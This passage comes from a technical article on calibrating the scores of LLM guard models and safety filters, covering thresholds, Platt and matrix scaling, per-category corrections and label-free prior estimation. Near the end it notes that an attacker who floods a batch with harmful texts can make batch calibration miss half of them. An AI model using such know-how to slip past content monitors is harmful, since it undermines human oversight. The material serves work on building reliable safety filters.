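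Those unchanged rates follow from algebra alone, so they don't show whether a better threshold was available. *PIDS-Bench* tested this separately by trying thresholds from 0 to 1 on both models and on a simpler word-counting classifier. The threshold had to keep F1 at 0.95 or above on ordinary test prompts while flagging at most 10 percent of the harmless security prompts taken from public sources. No threshold met both conditions. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest achievable rates of flagging those harmless prompts averaged 23 percent for DeBERTa, 28 percent for DistilBERT and 24 percent for the word counter. Because a positive-slope correction only moves the threshold, no such correction could meet both conditions either.

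The paper also claims that no monotone correction can bring a score from deep inside the "injection" region back across the boundary. That claim is too strong, because an offset of −4 lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.14. However, the same offset lowers the score of every real attack that scored 0.9 by the same amount.

The best threshold was a poor guide to how a detector behaves. Across five DeBERTa training runs with different random starting points, the threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. At those thresholds, the test F1 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0008. The equivalence proof doesn't cover this comparison because the runs produced five different models, but they show that 0.5 means little on an uncorrected scale.

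### When the order does change

A negative slope reverses the whole ranking, so an AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.08 and vice versa. This is the only case in which a slope and an offset can improve the ranking. For example, if an engineer has computed "safe" minus "unsafe" by mistake, a negative slope corrects the order of the scores.

With a slope of zero, the filter flags everything or nothing, and the AUROC is 0.5. This can happen when the labelled sample is small. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked LLM judges for the probability that an answer was correct and fitted Platt scaling to 24 labelled answers at a time, without allowing a negative slope. For their eight main judges, the slope fell below 0.01 in 20.3 percent of the fits. They attribute this to samples in which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all wrong. The average AUROC across all the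 fits dropped from 0.611 to 0.588.

Rounding can also destroy the order of the scores, even when the slope would preserve it. The sigmoid maps all large raw scores to probabilities just below 1, where a computer can store only a limited number of distinct values. BF16, a 16-bit format often used to run language models, has no number between about 0.996 and 1, so every raw score above 6.2 becomes exactly 1. In the example, this would happen to 48 percent of the benign texts and 98 percent of the harmful ones, and the AUROC calculated from the rounded probabilities would be about 0.75 instead of 0.92. With 32-bit numbers the limit is a raw score of about 17, which is still too low for the operator who wants a 1 percent false-positive rate and therefore needs a raw threshold of 19.96.

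Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found such ties in models that rank search results, in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*. One of these models converts two logits into a probability, as a guard model does. With all calculations in BF16, its ranking score could vary by 25.6 points out of 100 depending on how the software ordered tied documents. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the final step cut that range to 1.1 points, with no other change to the model.

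A correction can't separate texts whose scores have already been rounded to the same value, which is another reason to apply it to the raw scores. A slope below 1 then helps, because the example's 1 percent threshold becomes a corrected probability of 0.934, which any format can store precisely enough.

### What does improve

The correction in the example lowers the average log loss from 3.29 to 0.36. Giving every text a probability of 50 percent would have given a loss of 0.69, so the raw probabilities were worse than a constant guess, even though they ranked the texts well.

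To see where the improvement comes from, take all the texts with the same stated probability $p$, and let $c$ be the share of them that are harmful. Their average log loss splits into two parts:

$$-c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p) = \underbrace{c\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}}_{\text{calibration loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big[-c\ln c-(1-c)\ln(1-c)\big]}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

The calibration loss is zero if $p = c$ and positive otherwise. The discrimination loss depends on which texts share a score, not on $p$. It is small if nearly all the texts at each score are harmful or nearly all are benign. At a raw score of 6, the stated probability is 99.8 percent, but only 12 percent of the texts are harmful. Their average loss is 5.29, of which 4.92 is calibration loss. The remaining 0.37 is discrimination loss, which stays the same whatever probability the filter assigns to that score.

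Averaged over all texts, the calibration loss is 2.93, or 89 percent of the total. The correction removes all of it but cannot reduce the remaining 0.36. An increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged but can move the probabilities closer to the true frequencies or further away, so a badly fitted correction can raise the loss.

In practice nobody knows $c$ exactly. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, therefore measure calibration loss as the loss before an actual correction minus the loss after it, with the correction's constants fitted on data outside the test set. If the correction has the wrong functional form, this measure underestimates calibration loss, but it still gives the benefit of adding that correction.

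It may seem odd that moving a threshold can reduce the log loss to about a ninth of its value. The explanation is that log loss adds up the cost of errors at every possible threshold, a construction that Ferrer and Ramos describe for a whole family of losses. Suppose that at threshold $t$ a missed harmful text costs $1/t$ and a false alarm costs $1/(1-t)$. A harmful text with probability $p$ is missed at every threshold above $p$, so its total cost is

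$$\int_p^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\ln p,$$

which is exactly its log loss. The same calculation gives $-\ln(1-p)$ for a benign text. At each single threshold, the correction does no more than move the cut, but it does so at all thresholds at once, and the log loss counts every one of them.

### How much calibration should count

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration error should play no part in judging how good a classifier's probabilities are. The useless filter that scored every prompt 0.02 would have no calibration error. They also give a less extreme example with two image classifiers, measuring each one's log loss as a percentage of the loss from a system that ignores the images. The first classifier had been corrected and had almost no calibration loss, and its relative log loss was 10.1 percent. The second was uncorrected, and about 20 percent of its loss came from poor calibration, but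 its relative log loss was only 9.2 percent. The second classifier's probabilities were better overall, but a developer who chose by calibration error would have picked the first.

ECE can also understate how much a correction would help. In one test of whether two recordings have the same speaker, a system's ECE was 8.6 percent when calculated from the probability of one class and 1.8 percent when calculated from confidence. Both figures look modest, but 99.6 percent of the system's log loss was calibration loss, and correcting the scores with a slope and an offset removed nearly all of it.

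Ferrer and Ramos advise using calibration metrics while building a system to find out whether it needs a correction, and then comparing systems by their total loss. Someone choosing between two guard models would therefore fit a correction to each and compare their log loss on fresh texts. If the operator already knows how much weight to give each of the two kinds of error, the average weighted error at the matching threshold is a better basis for the choice, because log loss also reflects performance at thresholds the operator will never use.

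The argument for valuing calibration in its own right is that people base decisions on probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that anyone who acts on a perfectly calibrated probability as if it were the true one gets the best average result that any rule based on that score could give, for any loss function and any number of possible actions. Conversely, if acting on the stated probability is the best policy for every possible decision, the probability must be calibrated.

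A filter should flag a text if the expected loss from letting it through is at least the expected loss from flagging it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.1. The table applies this rule to the running example for three operators who share one guard model. Losses are averages per text, with the less serious kind of error counted as 1.

| The operator's costs | Threshold | Raw: benign / harmful flagged | Cost | Corrected: benign / harmful flagged | Cost |
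|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 9 times a false alarm | 0.1 | 91% / 99.96% | 0.46 | 54% / 98% | 0.35 |
| Equal costs | 0.5 | 84% / 99.9% | 0.42 | 16% / 84% | 0.16 |
| A false alarm costs 9 times a miss | 0.9 | 74% / 99.6% | 3.32 | 2% / 46% | 0.35 |

Each operator could instead search for a good raw threshold, and they would find 5.4, 12 and 18.6. That takes three searches, and a fourth if any operator's costs change, whereas all three could use the same calibrated score.

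No real predictor can be expected to be perfectly calibrated, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes, but the guarantee weakens gradually as calibration gets worse. Gopalan and Hu define the calibration decision loss as the most that anyone can lose by trusting the stated probabilities in a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that this loss is at most twice the ECE, when the ECE is calculated without bins from the probability of harm. With an ECE of 0.02, nobody can lose more than 0.04 by trusting the score.

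The two positions differ less than they seem to. The theorem guarantees the best decision that the score allows, so a poor score still leads to a poor decision. Ferrer and Ramos make the same point, and Gopalan and Hu concede that calibration doesn't make a predictor useful. Ferrer and Ramos are right that discrimination has to count when choosing between models. Once the model is chosen, calibration is useful in its own right if several people will use the score but weigh errors differently, if those weights may change, or if another program will combine the score with other probabilities.

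With one operator and one fixed threshold, calibration adds little. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that if the true chance of harm never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold gives the same best decisions as recalibrating. Finding the right threshold for a given weighting of errors takes the same labelled data as recalibrating. They also tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 different thresholds. ECE and three other measures of calibration error were very poor predictors of how much an operator would gain from recalibration, since a badly calibrated model can still put every text on the right side of the operator's threshold.

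The effect of rescaling is harder to judge when a person reads the scores. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) stresses that the benefit of calibrated probabilities depends on assumptions about the person using them. Ideally, that person would act on the numbers directly. A moderator who treats every score above 0.5 as proof of harm gains little from knowing that a score of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance of harm.

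The guarantee also applies only to the kind of traffic on which the score is calibrated. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling to a judge's scores on several tasks, then applied it to a held-out task, accepting answers with a probability of at least 0.5. The correction moved the threshold, as it always does, but to a worse place. The share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 percent, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

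### Why a moved threshold can be a large repair

In the running example, where both kinds of error count equally, the correction cuts the error rate from 42 to 16 percent. It lets through 68 more of every 100 benign texts, but also 16 more of every 100 harmful ones. No other threshold on this score gives fewer errors.

The gain is so large because the old threshold was in the wrong place. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that recalibration only helps on texts where the old and new decisions differ, and that the gain on each text is proportional to the distance between its true chance of harm and the threshold the costs call for. Here the decisions differ for raw scores between 0 and 12. Only 1.8 percent of texts with a raw score of 0 are harmful, so the filter was flagging texts that were almost certainly benign. An operator can check for a misplaced threshold by labelling a sample of texts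 that score close to it. Suppose the costs call for a threshold of 50 percent. If hardly any of the sampled texts are harmful, moving the threshold will help a great deal. If about half are harmful, the threshold is already right, and neither a new threshold nor a new slope and offset will do much.

A real language model can be just as far off. Ferrer and Ramos used GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative after showing it four examples in the prompt. Half the reviews were positive, and the model got 49.8 percent of the labels wrong, about the same as guessing. Its scores still contained most of the information needed to tell the reviews apart. Adjusting them with a slope and an offset, fitted by cross-validation, cut the error rate to 11.3 percent. Temperature scaling would have left it at 49.8 percent, and the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, would have done only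 slightly better than the adjustment, at 11.2 percent.

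## When several harm categories are corrected separately

Rescaling scores with a slope and an offset can't reorder texts that have only one score each, but many guard models score a text separately for each category of harm. Correcting each category's scores separately can change which texts rank highest overall and can catch more harmful texts at the same false-positive rate.

### Flagging a text if any category passes

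In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe an open-weight guard model with 14 categories, including fraud, self-harm and cyber offense. The model gives each category its own score between 0 and 1 and flags a text if any score is at least 0.5. To rank texts, they use the highest of the 14 scores, as Google does with ShieldGemma.

Suppose a filter has two categories, and an engineer subtracts 1 from every raw score in the first.

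| Text | Raw scores | Highest | Corrected scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and −3 | 2 | 1 and −3 | 1 |
| B | −3 and 1.5 | 1.5 | −4 and 1.5 | 1.5 |

Text A still outscores B in the first category, so that category's ROC curve stays the same, and the second category's scores haven't changed. But B now ranks above A overall. The correction has fixed a mistake if B is harmful and A is benign, but has introduced one if A is harmful and B is benign.

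The engineer could get the same result by setting one threshold per category, because correcting a category's scores with a positive slope is equivalent to moving that category's threshold. In the example, a corrected threshold of 1.2 is the same as raw thresholds of 2.2 for the first category and 1.2 for the second. These flag B but not A, which no single raw threshold can do. Conversely, the engineer can reproduce any set of raw thresholds $k_i$ by setting every slope to 1 and each offset to $-k_i$, then flagging texts with a corrected score of at least zero.

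Correcting each category separately still only moves thresholds, but it can move each one by a different amount, which can help a lot. Suppose benign texts have an average score of 2 in the first category and 0 in the second. Harmful texts average 3 points higher than benign texts in their own category and score like benign texts in the other. All scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The first category is therefore biased towards "unsafe", and an offset of −2 removes the bias.

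| | Raw threshold, category 1 | Raw threshold, category 2 | Benign texts flagged | Category 1 harms caught | Category 2 harms caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.65 | 3.65 | 5% | 91% | 30% |
| Offset of −2 on category 1 | 3.95 | 1.95 | 5% | 86% | 86% |

If the two kinds of harm are equally common, the correction raises recall from 60 to 86 percent with no increase in false positives. The AUROC within each category is 0.98 before and after. Without the correction, the first category produces nearly all of the allowed false positives, and the threshold is far too strict for the second.

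### Thresholds per category in practice

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Alibaba built to read the internal activations of the chatbot it protects. The guard flags a text if the score for any of 29 categories reaches that category's threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on held-out data, separately for queries and responses, and for text with and without images. The thresholds range from 10 to 99 percent.

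For drug crimes, three versions of the guard built on the same underlying model have thresholds of 25, 41 and 35 percent for text queries, and 64, 10 and 10 percent for queries with images. A threshold of 64 percent corresponds to a log-odds offset of −0.6, and one of 10 percent to an offset of +2.2. A threshold that suits one version of a guard can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same category and underlying model.

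Ovalle and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold of 0.5 and adjusting it using a labelled sample of one's own conversations, with separate thresholds for different types of harm if needed. With a single threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of safe requests, their guard caught 88 percent of harmful requests about coercive control but only 61 percent of those about chemical weapons. A lower threshold for chemical weapons might narrow that gap, although those requests may be harder to recognise.

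An operator can't tune the categories one at a time and add up the results, because their flags can overlap. If each of 14 thresholds flags 1 percent of benign texts, the filter as a whole would flag between 1 percent, if every category flags the same texts, and 14 percent, if no two categories flag the same text. The guard tested by Ovalle and colleagues flagged 11.6 percent of safe requests and 5.8 percent of safe responses at its default threshold.

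The overlap also affects recall. At the 5 percent limit, the same guard caught 83 of 96 harmful requests for sexual content, but the sexual-content score reached the threshold for only 71. The guard caught the other 12 through a different category, such as sex crimes. Raising the threshold for sex crimes could therefore let through requests that belong to another category.

Calibrating every category doesn't make the highest score a calibrated probability of harm either. Suppose a text has a 40 percent chance of involving fraud and, independently, a 40 percent chance of violating someone's privacy. The chance of at least one is 64 percent, but the highest score is 40 percent, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through. An engineer who needs one probability for the whole filter can fit a further Platt scaling to the highest corrected score. This scaling has a single input, so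 it can't change the ranking of texts.

### Choosing one label out of several

Qwen3Guard labels each text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", whichever has the highest logit. Suppose an engineer changes only the "controversial" logit. For each of the three texts in the table, the "safe" logit starts 1 point above the "controversial" logit, so the guard initially labels all three "safe".

| Logits: safe, controversial, unsafe | Add 1.5 | Multiply by 1.2 | Add half the "unsafe" logit |
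|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 4.5: controversial | 3.6: safe | 3.5: safe |
| 4, 3, 3 | 4.5: controversial | 3.6: safe | 4.5: controversial |
| 10, 9, 1 | 10.5: controversial | 10.8: controversial | 9.5: safe |

Adding an offset treats all three texts alike, because only the gap between the two logits matters. On a graph with one logit on each axis, the offset shifts the boundary between the labels without turning it. Under vector scaling, the boundary between labels $i$ and $j$ is the line

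$$v_i z_i + b_i = v_j z_j + b_j$$

If the slopes $v_i$ and $v_j$ differ, the line tilts, so multiplying by 1.2 changes the label of the third text but not the first, even though both have the same gap. The last column shows the effect of the off-diagonal terms in matrix scaling. The first two texts have identical "safe" and "controversial" logits, so only the "unsafe" logit determines which of them changes to "controversial".

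Because predicted labels can change, accuracy can rise or fall. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) compared correction methods on pretrained image classifiers in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, and every method except temperature scaling almost always lowered accuracy. Fitting a correction to minimize log loss does not guarantee that the number of mistakes will fall or even stay the same.

The single-threshold result still doesn't hold when the three labels are reduced to a yes-or-no decision. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard's score is the probability of "controversial" plus the probability of "unsafe". Suppose one text has logits of 0 for "safe", 1 for "controversial" and −5 for "unsafe", and another has 0, −5 and 0.5. Their strict scores are 73 percent and 62 percent. Subtracting 1 from every "controversial" logit lowers the first score to 50 percent and leaves the second at 62 percent, which reverses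 their ranking.

Ovalle and colleagues compared this model's strict score with a loose one that counts only the probability of "unsafe". When each could flag at most 5 percent of safe texts, the strict score caught 43.2 percent of harmful requests and the loose one 47.1 percent. For responses, the strict score caught more, 66.3 percent compared with 64.9 percent.

### Why two label tokens can be an exception

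Even a guard with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels can reorder texts after a correction, if the engineer rescales the two logits before subtracting one from the other. With $u$ for the "unsafe" logit and $s$ for the "safe" logit, vector scaling gives

$$(v_u u + b_u) - (v_s s + b_s) = v_u(u-s) + (v_u - v_s)\,s + (b_u - b_s)$$

If the slopes are equal, the middle term disappears, which leaves Platt scaling. If they differ, the corrected score also depends on how high the "safe" logit is. Suppose one text has an "unsafe" logit of 10 and a "safe" logit of 8, and another has 3 and 1.5. Their raw scores are 2 and 1.5. With a slope of 1 for "unsafe" and 1.2 for "safe", the corrected scores are 0.4 and 1.2, so the second text now ranks higher.

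This kind of reordering is hard to justify in advance. A model's probabilities don't depend on the overall level of its logits, so the usual training loss does nothing to keep that level meaningful. The level might still correlate with harm in a particular labelled sample, and the fit would then use that correlation. The engineer would need fresh texts to find out whether it holds outside the sample.

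The level of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary is more meaningful, because it depends on how much probability the model puts on the two labels together. But unequal slopes still reorder texts. With the slopes above, a text scores 2.66 if "unsafe" has a probability of 0.9 and "safe" has 0.1, but 3.58 if the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.001. After renormalisation, both texts have the same 90 percent probability of being unsafe.

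Renormalising first solves the problem. The two inputs are then $\ln p$ and $\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "unsafe", and the corrected log-odds are

$$c + a\ln p - b\ln(1-p)$$

This is beta calibration, which *Classifier Calibration* derives by assuming that the probabilities within each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $a/p + b/(1-p)$, which is always positive when $a$ and $b are positive. The correction therefore keeps the order of the texts and, like Platt scaling, can only move the threshold. With the same slopes and no offset, the text with logits of 10 and 8 scores 2.43 and the text with logits of 3 and 1.5 scores 1.84, so the first still ranks higher.

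*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* points out that Platt scaling is the special case $a = b$. The extra constant is useful when a guard is overconfident in only one direction. The corrected log-odds have slope $a$ at very low scores and slope $b$ at very high ones. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and no offset, the probability for a raw score of 5 falls from 99.3 to 92.4 percent, while the probability for a raw score of −5 stays at 0.7 percent.

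However, beta calibration always places the bend between its two slopes at a probability of 0.5. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) gives an example in which beta calibration fits poorly for this reason, while a curve with movable bends fits well. A guard with a strong, constant bias toward one label could have the same problem, since its correction curve may need to bend far from 0.5.

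With three or more labels, renormalising is no longer guaranteed to preserve the ranking. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and Song, 2019) extends beta calibration to many classes by passing log-probabilities through a linear layer and a softmax. This method, Dirichlet calibration, can change predicted labels, as matrix scaling can.

### Fitted slopes in language-model classification

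In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested separate slopes and offsets on language models that classify text after seeing 4, 8 or 16 labelled examples in the prompt. They used Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models with about 7 billion parameters on nine datasets, with 256 test texts per dataset, and averaged each result over five random seeds.

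Their method takes one label as the reference and computes the log-odds of every other label against it. Each of these log-odds gets its own slope and offset, and the slope may be negative. To fit the slopes and offsets without extra labelled data, the method puts some of the examples in the prompt, asks the model to classify the rest, and repeats this with different subsets. The final prediction is an average over several prompts.

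The effect was largest on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five labels from very negative to very positive. With eight examples, Qwen2 initially did barely better than guessing.

| Correction | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.16 |
| Offsets only | 22% | 0.10 |
| Slopes and offsets | 44% | 0.41 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels. Offsets alone didn't improve it here. For "negative" against "very negative", the average fitted slope was −0.19 and the average offset was −1.29. With those constants, "negative" is chosen over "very negative" only if the model's raw log-odds favour "very negative" by more than 6.8. The negative slope reversed the model's preference between these two labels, but it was so close to zero that the preference had little effect on the corrected scores.

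The task in TweetEval-Hate, classifying whether a tweet is hate speech, is closer to that of a safety filter. The table compares macro-F1, in percent, with that of batch calibration, which only shifts the scores, by an amount estimated from unlabelled texts.

| Examples in prompt | Model | No correction | Batch calibration | Slopes and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Qwen2 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
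| 4 | Llama 2 | 36.9 | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| 4 | Mistral | 54.5 | 61.7 | 37.4 |
| 8 | Qwen2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 53.6 |
| 8 | Llama 2 | 39.9 | 53.6 | 48.1 |
| 8 | Mistral | 59.6 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| 16 | Qwen2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 50.8 |
| 16 | Llama 2 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 46.7 |
| 16 | Mistral | 43.4 | 64.6 | 72.3 |

The fitted slopes did better than the shift alone in five of the nine cases and worse in four. With four examples, they made Mistral's results much worse, and those results also varied widely between seeds. Macro-F1 can also make a correction look better than it is. With eight examples, Qwen2's figures match those of a model that gives every tweet the same label. The correction raised its macro-F1 by 15.6 points but lowered its accuracy from 61.3 to 59.4 percent.

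Hate speech has only two labels, so for any one prompt the correction is Platt scaling with a slope that can be positive or negative. It can improve the decisions by moving the threshold or by reversing the ranking. Averaging over several prompts may also improve them, and it produces a new score instead of rescaling an existing one. The hate-speech results don't show how much each of the three contributed, so they are weaker evidence for fitted slopes than the SST-5 comparison.

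The method also depends on two restraints: a penalty for giving the same text different predictions under different prompts, and a limit that keeps the constants close to those of the uncorrected model. The method drops the limit if the model gets fewer than half of the fitting examples right, which is when a reversal is most plausible. In a test, fitting without either restraint lowered accuracy from 75.9 to 72.9 percent, while fitting with both raised it to 78.8 percent.

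### When the correction becomes a new classifier

Mattei and Loureiro note that matrix scaling is equivalent to training a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the original model's logits, so mathematically it is a new classifier. In practice, if thresholds on the separate scores could reproduce the filter's decisions, the engineer has only tuned the existing filter. Thresholds generally can't do this when the matrix has off-diagonal terms, because those terms let one category's score change how inputs rank in another.

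Suppose a harmful request scores −1 for illegal activities and 4 for fraud, while a benign one scores 0 and −4. The illegal-activities score ranks the benign request higher, and no slope, offset or threshold on that score alone can fix this. Adding half the fraud score gives the harmful request 1 and the benign one −2, which corrects the order and changes the ROC curve for illegal activities. Real guards may have room for such gains, since in the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, 11 of 110 harmful requests about illegal activities reached the threshold only in some other category.

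However, the new classifier can use only what is already in the scores, so if two texts have identical scores in every category, the matrix can't separate them. Berta and colleagues point out that no correction of this kind can reduce the discrimination part of the log loss. The ROC curve can still improve because they measure discrimination by the full list of scores, and the illegal-activities threshold didn't use the fraud score.

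The number of labels needed grows with the number of constants. For corrections with one slope and one offset per label, apart from the reference label, Gundem and colleagues give an error bound of the form

$$\text{excess error} \lesssim \text{approximation error} + \sqrt{\frac{2(n-1)}{N}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels to choose from and $N$ is the number of labelled examples. The approximation error is what would remain with unlimited data, because the true relationship may not be a straight line. The numerator under the root is the number of constants. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give a required sample size, but it does show how the requirement grows. For 14 separate category scores, slopes and offsets need 28 constants and a full matrix needs 210. If the same formula applies, the matrix needs 7.5 times as many labelled texts to keep the second term equally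 small.

The total number of labelled messages can be misleading because harmful examples are usually scarce. If 2 percent of traffic is harmful, labelling 10,000 random messages yields about 200 harmful ones, or roughly 14 for each of 14 equally common categories. One row of the matrix has 15 constants, which is more than the number of harmful examples available to fit it. Even a single threshold's recall is hard to estimate from so few examples. If the true recall is 80 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 14 examples, compared with 4 points with 100. Ovalle and colleagues used a test set with between 87 and 157 harmful requests per category, which takes deliberate collection rather than random sampling.

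Berta and colleagues developed structured penalties that make matrix scaling safer to try on a small sample. With 14 labels, the penalty on the off-diagonal terms is 13 times as strong as the one on the slopes, so fitting on a small sample gives nearly separate corrections for each label. An engineer can fit both the matrix and fully separate corrections, then compare them on fresh texts at the same overall false-positive rate. If the matrix doesn't catch more harmful texts, separate thresholds are simpler and easier to check.

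With far more labelled examples, there is less reason to restrict the new classifier to the label logits. *PGuard* trains a small module on the underlying model's internal activations, using about 229,000 text examples, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The activations can contain information about a text that is missing from the label logits, so a classifier trained on them can separate texts that no matrix applied to those logits could.

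## Correcting a constant lean towards "safe" or "unsafe"

A guard model can rank texts well and still label far too many of them "safe", or far too many "unsafe". If the lean is the same for every text, one constant, the offset in Platt scaling, corrects it with the slope left at 1.

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) asked Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model that also reads images, to judge a request for camera settings to photograph moving trains. The model gave "unsafe" a probability of 8.5 percent when the request came with a photo taken from above a rail yard, and 26.9 percent when the photo was taken on the track itself. It ranked the two scenes correctly, but both figures are below 50 percent, so it called both safe. Adding any offset between about 1.0 and 2.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" would correct the second label and leave the first unchanged.

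### The offset as a log ratio of priors

A prior is the probability of a label before anyone has read the text. A language model picks up a prior from its training data and from the wording of its instructions. Call its prior for "unsafe" $q$. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds for a text $x$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{unsafe})}{P(x\mid \text{safe})}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

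The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the text is of harmful texts than of benign ones. Suppose the model has this factor right, but the true share of harmful texts is $\pi$ instead of $q$. The correct odds then have $\pi$ in place of $q$, and taking logarithms gives

$$z^* = z + b, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The offset $b$ doesn't depend on the text $x$, so it is the same for every text. If a guard's prior for harmful texts is 20 percent but half of them are harmful, it needs an offset of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which is the constant lean in the first table of faults. If its prior is 50 percent but only 2 percent are harmful, it needs an offset of −3.9, which lowers a raw probability of 95 percent to 28 percent. If the model's likelihood ratios are also too extreme, it needs a slope as well.

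Temperature scaling has no offset, which can leave a large calibration error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on the confidence that models state in their own answers to test questions. On one set of questions, the best temperature cut Gemma3-1B's ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling, which has an offset, cut it to 0.030. But the stated confidence of models that size hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC near 0.5, and the offset had mostly shifted that confidence towards their average accuracy.

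An operator can apply an offset even to a closed model that returns only a verdict. OpenAI's API lets developers add a number to a token's logit before the model chooses its answer. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this setting to move the threshold. Adding $b$ to the "unsafe" logit changes $u - s$ to $u - s + b$, so the model writes the verdict that the corrected score would give. The method also adds 50 to both label tokens' logits, which leaves the difference between them unchanged but makes the model very unlikely to choose any other token.

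### Estimating the offset without labels

The formula needs two numbers, the model's prior and the true share of harmful texts. Three methods try to supply them without labelled texts.

Contextual calibration sends the model its usual instructions with a content-free input, such as a space or "N/A", in place of the text. It treats the resulting probability as the model's prior. The offset is the negative of that input's raw score, so the content-free input always ends up at 50 percent.

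Batch calibration runs the model on a batch of unlabelled texts and takes the average output as the prior. Some versions average the probabilities and others the raw scores, but both give the average text about a 50 percent chance of being unsafe.

*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues, 2023) also averages the model's probabilities over unlabelled texts, but then factors in the share of each label that the operator expects. If the operator has no estimate, the method assumes equal shares, and for two labels the formula becomes batch calibration. The paper notes that contextual calibration is the special case in which the unlabelled texts are blank.

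The average probability is only an approximation to the model's prior, so they also derive an exact version. It adjusts $b$ until the average corrected probability equals the expected share:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(z_i+b) = \pi$$

Choosing the offset so that the average predicted probability of harm matches the known share of harmful texts satisfies the first of the two conditions for a Platt fit, with the slope held at 1. Estienne and colleagues found that this gives the same results as fitting the offset to labelled texts. The labels affect the offset only through the number of texts marked harmful, so an operator who knows that 2 percent of the traffic is harmful can set the offset without knowing which texts those are.

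The equation also shows the weakness of every label-free method. As $b$ increases, the left-hand side rises from 0 to 1, so each assumed share of harmful texts has its own offset, and we can't tell from unlabelled texts which pair is right. If a guard flags 30 percent of the traffic, it may be leaning towards "unsafe", or 30 percent of the traffic may be harmful.

A hypothetical guard with no lean shows how the methods fail. It gives a harm probability of 0.9 to 90 percent of harmful texts and 10 percent of benign ones, and 0.1 to all the rest, including a blank message. These probabilities are exactly right when half the traffic is harmful. The methods give the following results on traffic with 2 percent harmful texts.

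| Method | Offset | Texts first scored 0.9 | Texts first scored 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Contextual calibration | +2.2 | 99% | 50% |
| Batch calibration | +1.4 | 97% | 32% |
| Prior adaptation, approximate | −2.5 | 43% | 0.9% |
| Prior adaptation, exact | −3.9 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| *True share that is harmful* | | 15.5% | 0.2% |

Batch calibration moves the scores the wrong way because it treats the scarcity of harmful texts as a lean towards "safe". A good guard should be fairly sure that a blank message is safe, but contextual calibration treats this correct judgement as a bias and removes it. At a threshold of 0.5, this guard would then flag every text.

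Estienne and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and four classification tasks with between 2 and 14 labels. With no examples in the prompt, the method lowered the error rate on three of the four tasks using as few as 10 unlabelled texts. With 600 texts, it consistently beat contextual calibration. The approximate and exact versions did about equally well, but the labels in most of these tasks were close to evenly distributed, so the tests were unlikely to show the gap in the table.

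These corrections failed when the label shares were poorly estimated. On the 14-label task, when the shares were estimated by counting labels in fewer than 80 examples, the correction did more harm than good, and assuming equal shares worked better. Fitting a slope as well as offsets to the labelled texts was consistently better still, especially in log loss, as would be expected if GPT-2 XL had the wrong confidence as well as the wrong prior.

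### Batch calibration when harmful texts are rare

The guard in the running example has normally distributed raw scores, with a mean of 6 for benign texts, a mean of 18 for harmful ones and a standard deviation of 6 for each. If half the batch is harmful, the average score is 12, which is the ideal threshold when both kinds of error are equally bad. If 2 percent is harmful, the average falls to 6.24, and a threshold there flags 48 percent of the benign texts. If a coordinated attack fills the batch with harmful texts, the average rises to 18 and the guard misses half of them.

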